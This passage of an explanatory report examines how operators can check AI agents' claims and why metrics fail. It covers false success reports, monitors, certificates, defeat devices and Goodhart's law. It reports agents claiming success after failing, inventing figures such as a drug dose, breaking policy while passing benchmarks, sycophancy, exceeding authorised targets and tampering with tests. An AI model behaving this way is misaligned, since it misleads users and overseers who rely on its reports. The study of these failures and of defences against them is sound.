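Agents seem more likely to admit failures that are obvious. One developer had two models attempt four small browser tasks 20 times each, and used a separate program to check the final page. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and no run ended with an admission of failure. When the developer ended the login session partway through a task, which brought back the login page, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The test was small and nobody else has repeated it, but it fits the earlier finding that agents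 detect faults far less often when there is no error message.

The developer also saw a third model undo its own work. It logged in to a website and correctly took the "Logout" link as proof that it had logged in. Then it clicked the link, saw the "Login" link return, and reported this as proof of a successful login.

### What step telemetry can detect

An operator can also watch for trouble during a run. *Step telemetry* is the data an agent produces at each step, such as its text, the tool it called and how long the call took. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns from healthy runs what usually comes next and then measures how surprising each new step is. Because a single odd step may mean nothing, the monitor keeps a running total:

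$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-\kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step *t*, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal variation. If the allowance is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 0.8, the total grows by 0.3 a step and reaches an alarm level of 3 after ten steps. Steps with a surprise below the allowance bring the total back towards zero.

Dubey tested the monitor on 2,823 runs and injected most of the failures in them. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the set of runs. It caught at most 20% of the runs in which an agent received the wrong document, because the agent can still work normally. The monitor also needs recalibrating for each model. Its AUROC was just 0.53 when it learned from one model's runs and was tested on another's, but rose to 0.89 when it learned from the second model's own healthy runs.

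Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitor could not detect those seven, but a five-line program caught them all, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call. In three other failures, the agent made up a count, and the monitor caught one of them.

Fixed rules worked better for tasks with a numerical answer. One rule recalculated the agent's total from the results its tools had returned, and another checked that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of the healthy runs. On 120 new runs, the rules caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The second rule requires someone to know which calls a task needs,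 and neither rule can detect a plausible but wrong number that came from a tool.

Dubey also measured an AI judge, which caught about 55% of failures and raised false alarms in about 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data. This is consistent with Advani's results, because a transcript shows drift but often doesn't show that a record is wrong.

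Early detection can make a failure repairable. Dubey returned failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered information and told the agent which check it had failed. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Also giving the agent the correct figure did not improve the results.

### Whether newer models report more honestly

It isn't clear whether false success has become rarer in the newest models. Advani's count includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but none of their late-2026 successors, and ThinkingBox's 67% figure covers only the first 12 models.

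In the later ThinkingBox results, 96% to 97% of the failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra included a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. A program that searches the whole tool log for unresolved errors might therefore catch many failures that a check of the last response would miss. It could also raise many false alarms, because these models averaged about two tool errors per run, and many runs with errors probably still succeeded.

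OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a model can stay within its authorised target and still give a false report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

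*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which found cases where the model skipped checks that needed almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows to be false.

An improvement on one kind of failure may not carry over to others. OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to be less deceptive, and in tests by Guo and colleagues it always disclosed when a document did not exist online. But when its file-reading tool was broken, it answered without disclosing the fault 62.5% of the time.

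### Deception, hallucination or a habit from training

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review. Claude Code said it had reviewed all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Researchers disagree about how to explain such behaviour.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that models cheat and lie to achieve a goal. He described the apparent laziness as *reward hacking*, in which a model takes the easiest route to a good score despite its instructions. Advani suggests that falsely reporting success could count as a form of hallucination, in which the model makes an unsupported statement about its own work. Guo and colleagues disagree, because their logs often show that the agent had detected the failure. In one log, the agent recorded "Dose found: None" for a drug and then gave a specific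 dose.

Guo and colleagues call a report deceptive if it makes a failed run look successful, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. They suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat a brief tool error as a minor problem. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, also blames training. He told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers, and that developers then pushed models to be concise to save money, which can lead the models to do less than the user asked.

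These explanations can all be partly right, since training could produce both confusion and concealment. The agent that logged itself out probably misread the page, and Wu's assistant probably misread the error messages it turned into a news story. The agent that recorded a missing dose had the information it needed to report honestly. The large effect of the failure-reporting tool in one test suggests that some agents hide a problem because they have no obvious way to report it. But many still hid problems when they had the tool, so the lack of a way to report them can't be the whole explanation.

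An operator needs to check outcomes whichever explanation is right, but some other decisions depend on the cause. If agents are mostly confused, clearer error messages should help, and their logs are reasonably good evidence. If agents conceal failures they have recognised, the operator should keep logs that the agent can't edit and be unpredictable about which runs to inspect. Another copy of the same model would also be a risky monitor, because it might conceal the same failures. If the behaviour is a habit from training, its rate could change with every model update, so the operator should measure it again after each one.

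### A procedure for handling the agent's claim

The procedure below treats the agent's claim as one piece of data. The hotel agent is a convenient example.

1. Before the run, write down what the records should contain afterwards and what must stay unchanged. For the quiet-room request, one booking gains a preference, one ticket closes and every other booking stays the same.
2. Store this check where the agent can't read or edit it, since agents sometimes tamper with tests.
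3. Let the agent answer "done", "not done" or "not sure", with room for a reason. If its answer has to follow a fixed format, include all three options in the format.
4. Save the agent's answer with the time, but don't let it close the ticket or start the next job.
5. Have a separate program read the records directly and look for wrong values, missing changes and extra ones.
6. Compare the claim with the result of the check:

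| | Records are correct | Records are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports success** | Accept the work | False success: stop any work that depends on it and alert someone |
| **Agent reports failure** | Don't retry, because that could repeat the change | Honest failure: repair it or pass it to a person |

Even if nobody can specify the full result in advance, the operator can check for an empty last step, missing tool calls, unresolved errors and totals that don't match the tool results. A text classifier trained on the operator's own runs can then flag which of the remaining runs a person should review. The person should also review a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many false successes the classifier misses.

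The operator should record results separately for each kind of task and each model version. If the agent begins to report fewer failures, checking its reports against the records can show whether it is failing less often or reporting a smaller share of its failures.

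## Judging compliance labels and readings that someone has reason to fake

A certificate is often better evidence than an agent's own report, because it comes from an outside assessor who didn't do the work. But an assessor usually examines a system once, against a rule that most people who see the certificate have never read.

How far a compliance label can be trusted depends on which rule was checked, which version of the system was assessed, when, and who paid the assessor. Suppose an insurer buys a program that sorts claims, and the vendor displays a security certificate. In March, an assessor confirmed that only authorised staff could open version 2.1. In June, the vendor released version 2.2, which rejects valid claims. The certificate is genuine, but it covers only access, and nobody assessed the new version. The vendor also chose and paid the assessor, and an assessor who often fails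 applicants may lose them to a more lenient competitor.

### Who applies for a seal

Insurers worry that the people keenest to buy a policy are those most likely to claim. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can affect trust seals too. A site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop whose customers already trust it, so the site will probably apply if the assessment is easy to pass.

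Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman used ratings from the company SiteAdvisor as the ground truth. SiteAdvisor's programs automatically visited sites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages that followed. They also installed every download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine.

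| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so a visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should have become slightly more suspicious. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

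TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither claim shows that the certified sites were better than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rule didn't cover. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal information, but it set no limit on how much email they sent or what software they offered. A site that sent hundreds of messages a week could have been correctly certified under that rule. Edelman answers that visitors treat a seal as a sign of good conduct in general, so the study measured what they cared about. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so the choice of measure calls for some caution.

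BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record on complaints. This may explain its better result, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only three bad sites, and the estimated difference was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman counted. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

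If a seal is uninformative, people should eventually ignore it, and sites should stop paying for it. But Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, so they may trust a seal for years because its first members were reputable. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 later got a bad rating, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 did. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so the increase shows that worse sites joined, not that existing members got worse.

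TRUSTe's seals could also be out of date. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) approved a settlement in which TRUSTe paid $200,000. During those years, a site overdue for recertification displayed the same seal as one TRUSTe had just assessed.

### The padlock on a fraudulent website

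The padlock in a browser's address bar showed that the browser was connected to the site through a secure protocol called HTTPS, so nobody in between could read or change the traffic. It didn't show that whoever ran the site was honest. But according to Krebs on Security (2018), people were once told to look for the padlock to tell real shops from phishing sites, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords and card details.

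The security company PhishLabs tracked how many phishing sites had the padlock:

| Period | Phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | Under 3% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | Nearly 25% |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% |
| Third quarter of 2020 | About 80% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 83% |

The old advice had some basis. At the end of 2016, about 45% of the pages that Firefox loaded used HTTPS. Comparing page loads with sites is rough, but it suggests a likelihood ratio below 0.07, nearly as good as the hypothetical outcome check that missed 5% of faults. By the third quarter of 2020, HTTPS was more common on phishing sites than on websites generally, according to PhishLabs. The padlock was by then very slight evidence against a site, although it still correctly indicated an encrypted connection.

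Phishers could get the padlock easily. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) found that 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were of the weakest kind, which providers often issue free after checking only that the applicant controls the domain name. Someone who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address passes that check. PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with the kind of certificate that requires the most checks on the owner, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. The stricter checks kept out dishonest applicants, but they couldn't protect visitors to an honest site that was hacked later.

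Google's Chrome team eventually dropped the padlock. Only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what it meant, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). By then HTTPS accounted for over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows. The team scheduled a neutral settings icon to replace the padlock in Chrome 117, in September 2023. Chrome would still warn people about connections without HTTPS, according to the same post. As with a heartbeat, the signal was now informative only when it was missing.

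### What AI certificates cover in late 2026

A buyer of an AI system is likely to see three kinds of label, none of which guarantees that the system's answers are correct.

| Label | What it covers | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | It normally stays valid for three years, with yearly audits |
| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act | A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment |
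| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as privacy | The report still describes the earlier date or period |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI systems. To certify a company, an auditor checks, for example, whether it assesses the risks of its AI systems and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers began seven months later. The certificate remained accurate because it covered how the company managed its work, not how well the model answered on a given day.

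The EU's assessment is closer to a test of the system itself, but for most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as screening job applicants, providers assess their own systems. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Somebody therefore has to notice the change and judge its effect, which is difficult when a recruitment company rents its model from a developer that updates it remotely. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a buyer should check which duties applied when the provider made its assessment.

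SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Type 2 is better evidence, but a company can replace its model the day after the period ends and keep showing customers the same report.

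All of this depends on the auditor doing the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a company that sells compliance automation, of undermining independent auditing. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleges that Delve generated audit conclusions before the observation periods ended and marked controls as effective when evidence was missing. The accusations draw on leaked reports. In *Delve*, DeepDelver describes working for one of the few hundred clients that received an email about the leak. Inc. reports that the accusations also include identical audit reports and fabricated evidence, and that several clients have announced they are moving to other platforms.

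Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the evidence it allegedly filled in for clients consisted of standard templates. Similar wording in many reports doesn't show whether the claims are true, because honest reports written from one template would also look alike. A conclusion written before the end of the period it covers would be much harder to explain.

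A customer can learn more from the audit report than from the badge on a vendor's website, because the report names the auditor, defines the system and gives the dates. A Type 2 report also lists the tests and any exceptions. The customer can also ask the auditor whether the model now in use is the one that was running during the audit.

### Passing a test by breaking the rules

A benchmark score is also a kind of compliance label. It means that an agent met a stated criterion on a particular set of tasks, and that criterion often covers only the final result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for *corrupt successes*, in which an agent gets the right result but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer along the way.

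They ran three models on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It received the company's policy, the correct answer and the full transcript, and it checked six things:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data from its tools correctly.
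- It respected the customer's instructions.
- It answered the customer's questions.

A run had to pass the benchmark and all six checks to count as a clean success.

| Model and tasks | Passed the benchmark | Also passed all six checks | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
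| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

An operator choosing between Kimi and Mistral for retail work would pick Mistral from the benchmark scores and Kimi from the clean successes.

In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the customer a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged, so the run passed. In another run, the agent booked the correct flight but told the passenger it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

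AI judges did badly at detecting false success in Advani's tests, so Cao and colleagues checked the findings of the judge they used. For violations that involved a forbidden or unnecessary action, they compared the agent's actions with the list that the task required, which confirmed about 90% of the judge's findings. They also read 150 randomly chosen findings of other kinds and confirmed 134. They read all 131 airline runs the judge had labelled corrupt successes and agreed with 94% to 95% of the labels for each model. The judge's task was easier than the one in Advani's tests because it involved finding specific contradictions between documents the judge had been given.

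These checks show that most of the reported violations were real, but not how many the judge missed. GPT-5 graded its own runs and might have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes, so its lead over the other models is less certain than the finding that violations occur. The six checks treat all violations as equally serious, whether the agent ignored a question or gave away money. An operator could instead weight each violation by its severity.

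Some of the passes came from faults in the benchmark. One agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the customer a new booking that the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed only because the benchmark would have treated the new booking as an unauthorised change, and it was never made.

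### A car that detected its emissions test

The agents in that study had no apparent way to behave differently when someone was grading them. Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In the US laboratory test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The wheels turn, but nobody needs to steer. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, issued in September 2015, describes software that used the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to work out whether the car was being tested. Contag and colleagues, who analysed the engine software in 2017, found that it also compared the distance driven over time with the official test patterns. Its logic amounted to this:

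```
if the driving matches an official test:
    run the emission controls fully
else:
    run them less
```

The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, but the car's exhaust was clean only during the test, so repeating the test would have given the same result.

In 2013, West Virginia University researchers measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable analysers, for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty portable equipment probably didn't cause the high Volkswagen readings.

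The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen attributed the excess to technical problems and recalled about 500,000 US cars for a software update that December, but California's air regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The first affected cars were 2009 models, so the test had given false healthy readings for more than four years before anyone measured the difference, and for about seven before the company explained it.

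### Old readings in place of new ones

Volkswagen's software changed the car's real behaviour during a test. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, left the plant running badly and changed the readings.

The plant used centrifuges, which separate uranium gas by spinning at high speed. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an early version of the worm that closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop during the attack. The operators' screens showed a healthy plant, and the automatic protection system received the same recorded values. A later version damaged centrifuges by changing their speed.

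A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. Analysts took several more months to work out its purpose. Someone had submitted a copy of the early version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody has established how long the replay ran at the plant. The operators did have other evidence, because centrifuges were breaking. By one outside estimate, the plant replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010.

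### Signed readings

A *digital signature* can show whether anyone changed a reading on its way to the operator. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a number from each reading. The receiver checks that number with a matching public key, and the check fails if the reading has changed. A signature alone doesn't stop someone from replaying an old message, because its signature is still valid. So the sensor has to include the time or a message serial number in what it signs, and the receiver has to reject anything out of date.

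A valid signature shows which device sent a reading but doesn't show that the reading is true. An Argo float with a faulty pressure sensor could have signed its false zeros. At Natanz, the worm ran on the controllers that handled the readings, so a signature added there would have covered the replayed values too. A signature added inside each sensor would have been harder to bypass, but someone can still make a thermometer sign a false temperature by holding an ice pack against it.

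### Watermarks in the physical process

*Physical watermarking* tests whether readings respond to what the equipment is doing now. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed the method in 2009 as a defence against replayed readings. The controller adds a small random change to each command and checks that the next reading shows its effect. A recording shows the effects of earlier random changes, so it doesn't match.

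In a simplified version, suppose that each random change has a variance of $s^2$ and shifts the next reading by *b* times its size. The sensor's own noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$. The controller subtracts the reading it expected from the one it received. If the reading is live, only the noise remains. If it is a replay, the difference also contains the effect of the old random change and lacks the effect of the new one:

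$$\text{Variance if live}=\sigma^2\qquad\text{Variance if replayed}=\sigma^2+2b^2s^2$$

In a heated tank, for example, random changes might typically shift the temperature by 0.1 degrees, with sensor noise also about 0.1 degrees. The average squared difference would then be 0.01 for live readings and 0.03 for replayed ones. The two are hard to tell apart from a single reading but easy from an average over 100. With one reading a second and an alarm level of 0.018, a false alarm would occur roughly once every two years, and the check would catch more than 99.9% of replays within 100 seconds. These figures assume the noise is random and the operator has an accurate model of the tank.

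The random changes make the process a little less steady and can add wear. Larger changes make a replay easier to detect but worsen both effects. An attacker who can read the random changes and predict the tank's response can also fake suitable readings, so a device the attacker doesn't control has to generate and check the watermark. The method also won't find an ordinary calibration error, because the readings from a thermometer that is always three degrees low still rise and fall with each change in heating.

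Operators can use the same idea in software. They could test a backup service by storing a new random string each day and then retrieving it. A service that returned the previous day's string, or a fixed "success", would fail.

### Measuring without warning

The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars because an ordinary road lacked the cues that the software relied on. Since 2017, the EU has required an on-road test for new car models, but that test also has cues, because the equipment adds weight at the back and the route and driving style have to stay within published limits. Roadside instruments that measure the exhaust of passing cars give a driver or a car almost no warning, but they measure each car for less than a second, so an inspector needs readings from many cars to judge a model.

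Synthetic transactions can also contain cues that they are tests. If every test claim comes from a customer called "Test" at three in the morning, a program can handle those claims correctly and all the others badly. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer may have added a special rule for test accounts years earlier and forgotten about it. Test cases should use realistic names and amounts and arrive at ordinary times, and the list of test cases should be stored where the system can't read it.

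If an operator chooses which real cases to inspect only after the system has finished them, the system has no test to detect while it works. The inspector then has to establish the right answer for each case, which may mean phoning a claimant or asking an employer for weekly wages, and privacy rules may limit access to the records. The inspection also comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it examines, so payments and other actions that are hard to reverse need a check before they take effect.

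## What happens to a metric under optimisation pressure

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately deceived a test, but a metric can also stop being informative without anyone intending it. This can happen because of *optimisation pressure*, which is any process that favours whatever scores well on the metric. Training an AI model on a score creates this pressure, and so does paying staff by a score or picking the best-scoring of many systems.

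In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. Both versions are called Goodhart's law. A metric under pressure doesn't always break down, however. The result depends on how the metric goes wrong and how strong the pressure is.

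### Four ways a metric and its goal separate

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished. Suppose a company uses an unattended agent to answer customers and judges each version of the agent by the share of support tickets that stay closed for a week.

*Selection on noise*, or regressional Goodhart, happens even when nobody is gaming the metric. If the company tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that version is probably good, but it was probably also tested during an easy week. Its score will tend to fall when the company measures it again.

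In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the metric tracked the goal. Among ordinary versions of the agent, short conversations may correlate with satisfied customers. A version that closes every ticket after one message is far outside that range, so the old correlation is weak evidence that its customers are satisfied.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from a mistake about what causes what. Tickets stay closed when the agent solves the problem, but they also stay closed when the company hides the "reopen" button without solving anything. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a program that scores answers may learn to favour length, and a model trained on its scores can then add words without adding information.

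*Adversarial* Goodhart is deliberate gaming of a metric. The agent could open a new ticket for a returning customer instead of reopening the old one. Phishers did something similar when they got the browser padlock for their sites.

A second measurement corrects for noise but not for a flaw in the metric that the system can exploit, because exploiting the flaw will raise the second score too. An operator therefore needs some idea of which problem is present before choosing a remedy.

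### Choosing the best of a thousand

Selection on noise is simple enough to calculate. Let a candidate's score be

$$U=V+E$$

where *V* is its true value and *E* is the measurement error. Suppose both are normal, independent of each other, and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A true value of 0 is then average, and 1 is one standard deviation better.

1. The variances add, so *U* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
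2. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The best score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.
4. *V* and *E* have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The winner's true value is about 2.3.

If the variances differ, the expected true value for a score of *u* is

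$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,u$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. With an error variance of 3, only a quarter of the winning score would be real.

Half of the winning score is noise, but choosing by the noisy metric still achieved about 71% of the possible gain. A candidate picked at random would have a true value of 0 on average, and one picked with perfect knowledge would have 3.24. More candidates would increase the winner's true value further, but the score would overstate it by a growing amount.

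### When a few errors are enormous

That result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires some real value too. Extreme errors are much more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution. For example, a timer might usually be accurate to within a few percent but occasionally record a one-hour job as taking a millisecond. If someone uses this timer to pick the fastest of many programs, the winner will probably be one the timer misread, and its true speed is probably ordinary.

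The table compares the two shapes of error, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to that variance.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average true value, normal error | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
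| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The shape of the error hardly matters with ten candidates. With heavy-tailed error, the winning candidate's true value peaks at around 50 candidates and then falls towards zero while its score keeps rising, so choosing from a million candidates is barely better than choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider all candidates whose score is at least *t*, and raise *t* without limit:

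$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+E\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In words, the highest-scoring candidates end up no better than average. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two errors add up to a very large number, one of them is nearly always responsible.
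- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors.

The last assumption fails when a few candidates really are extraordinary, as with investments. A very high score could then reflect a very high value.

Kwa and colleagues prove that tougher selection raises the expected true value without limit if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail is thinner than an exponential one, and the true value has no upper limit. Without independence, an error that averages zero at every level of true value isn't enough. In one of their counterexamples, the error is large for mediocre candidates (a true value between −1 and 1) and zero for everyone else. Nearly all the top scores then belong to mediocre candidates, so tougher selection eventually stops raising the average true value of those selected. The paper gives the limit of that average as 0, though it works out at 1.

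Heavy-tailed error can also defeat a common training safeguard, which penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by *KL divergence*. Suppose ordinary answers score about 1, but one in 1,000 scores 10,000 because of a scoring error. The average is then about 11, although the other 999 answers haven't changed. If the tail is heavy enough, training can raise the average score without limit while the penalty stays near zero and the model becomes no more useful.

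*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. For a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails, the score grows at most about as fast as a power of log *n*, so it can't rise as sharply as it can in training. But the family excludes the distribution in the table, and a limit on the score doesn't guarantee that the true value rises.

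In the worst outcome described so far, the metric improves but the goal does not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law and distinguish it from a strong form, in which over-optimising the metric harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

### How much pressure a metric can take

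Mild optimisation of a good metric usually improves the outcome. Even the heavy-tailed example shows a large gain with ten candidates, but in practice it is hard to know when to stop optimising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in 2022. They used one large *reward model*, a program that scores answers, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the small models and watched the large model's score. It rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, they found that the gain followed

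$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its models weren't capable enough to game the score deliberately, so the formula may fail for stronger ones.

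Kwa and colleagues later tested two publicly available reward models and found mostly thin tails. Under their theorem, thin tails should have protected the true value if the errors were independent of it, so they suspect that the errors in the earlier experiment were not independent. Whatever earns an answer an undeservedly high score may also make the answer worse.

Newer studies suggest that where a metric's errors fall matters as much as how large they are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines a simulated metric that ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. The results may look acceptable under mild optimisation pressure, but they collapse as the pressure grows. Errors among the worst answers do much less damage, because ranking the high-quality answers accurately is enough to guide training well.

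Optimising a flawed metric can help at first or do harm from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) found both outcomes in a model small enough to solve exactly. When the metric scored rare, poor answers too highly, optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but further pressure lowered it to 0.40. When the metric scored an already common answer too highly, the true reward fell from the start. Mild pressure is therefore safe only if the metric scores the system's existing behaviour roughly correctly, which an operator can check beforehand.

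### A chatbot update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive results.

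By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

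The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, so they had the same weakness as the training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to flatter them, and a test based on the same ratings will tend to give that model a high score. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

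### Coding agents that change the test

Programmers use automated tests to check whether code works. An agent scored on passing tests can raise its score by writing correct code or by interfering with the tests. Interfering with the tests is another form of the reward hacking that Bengio described.

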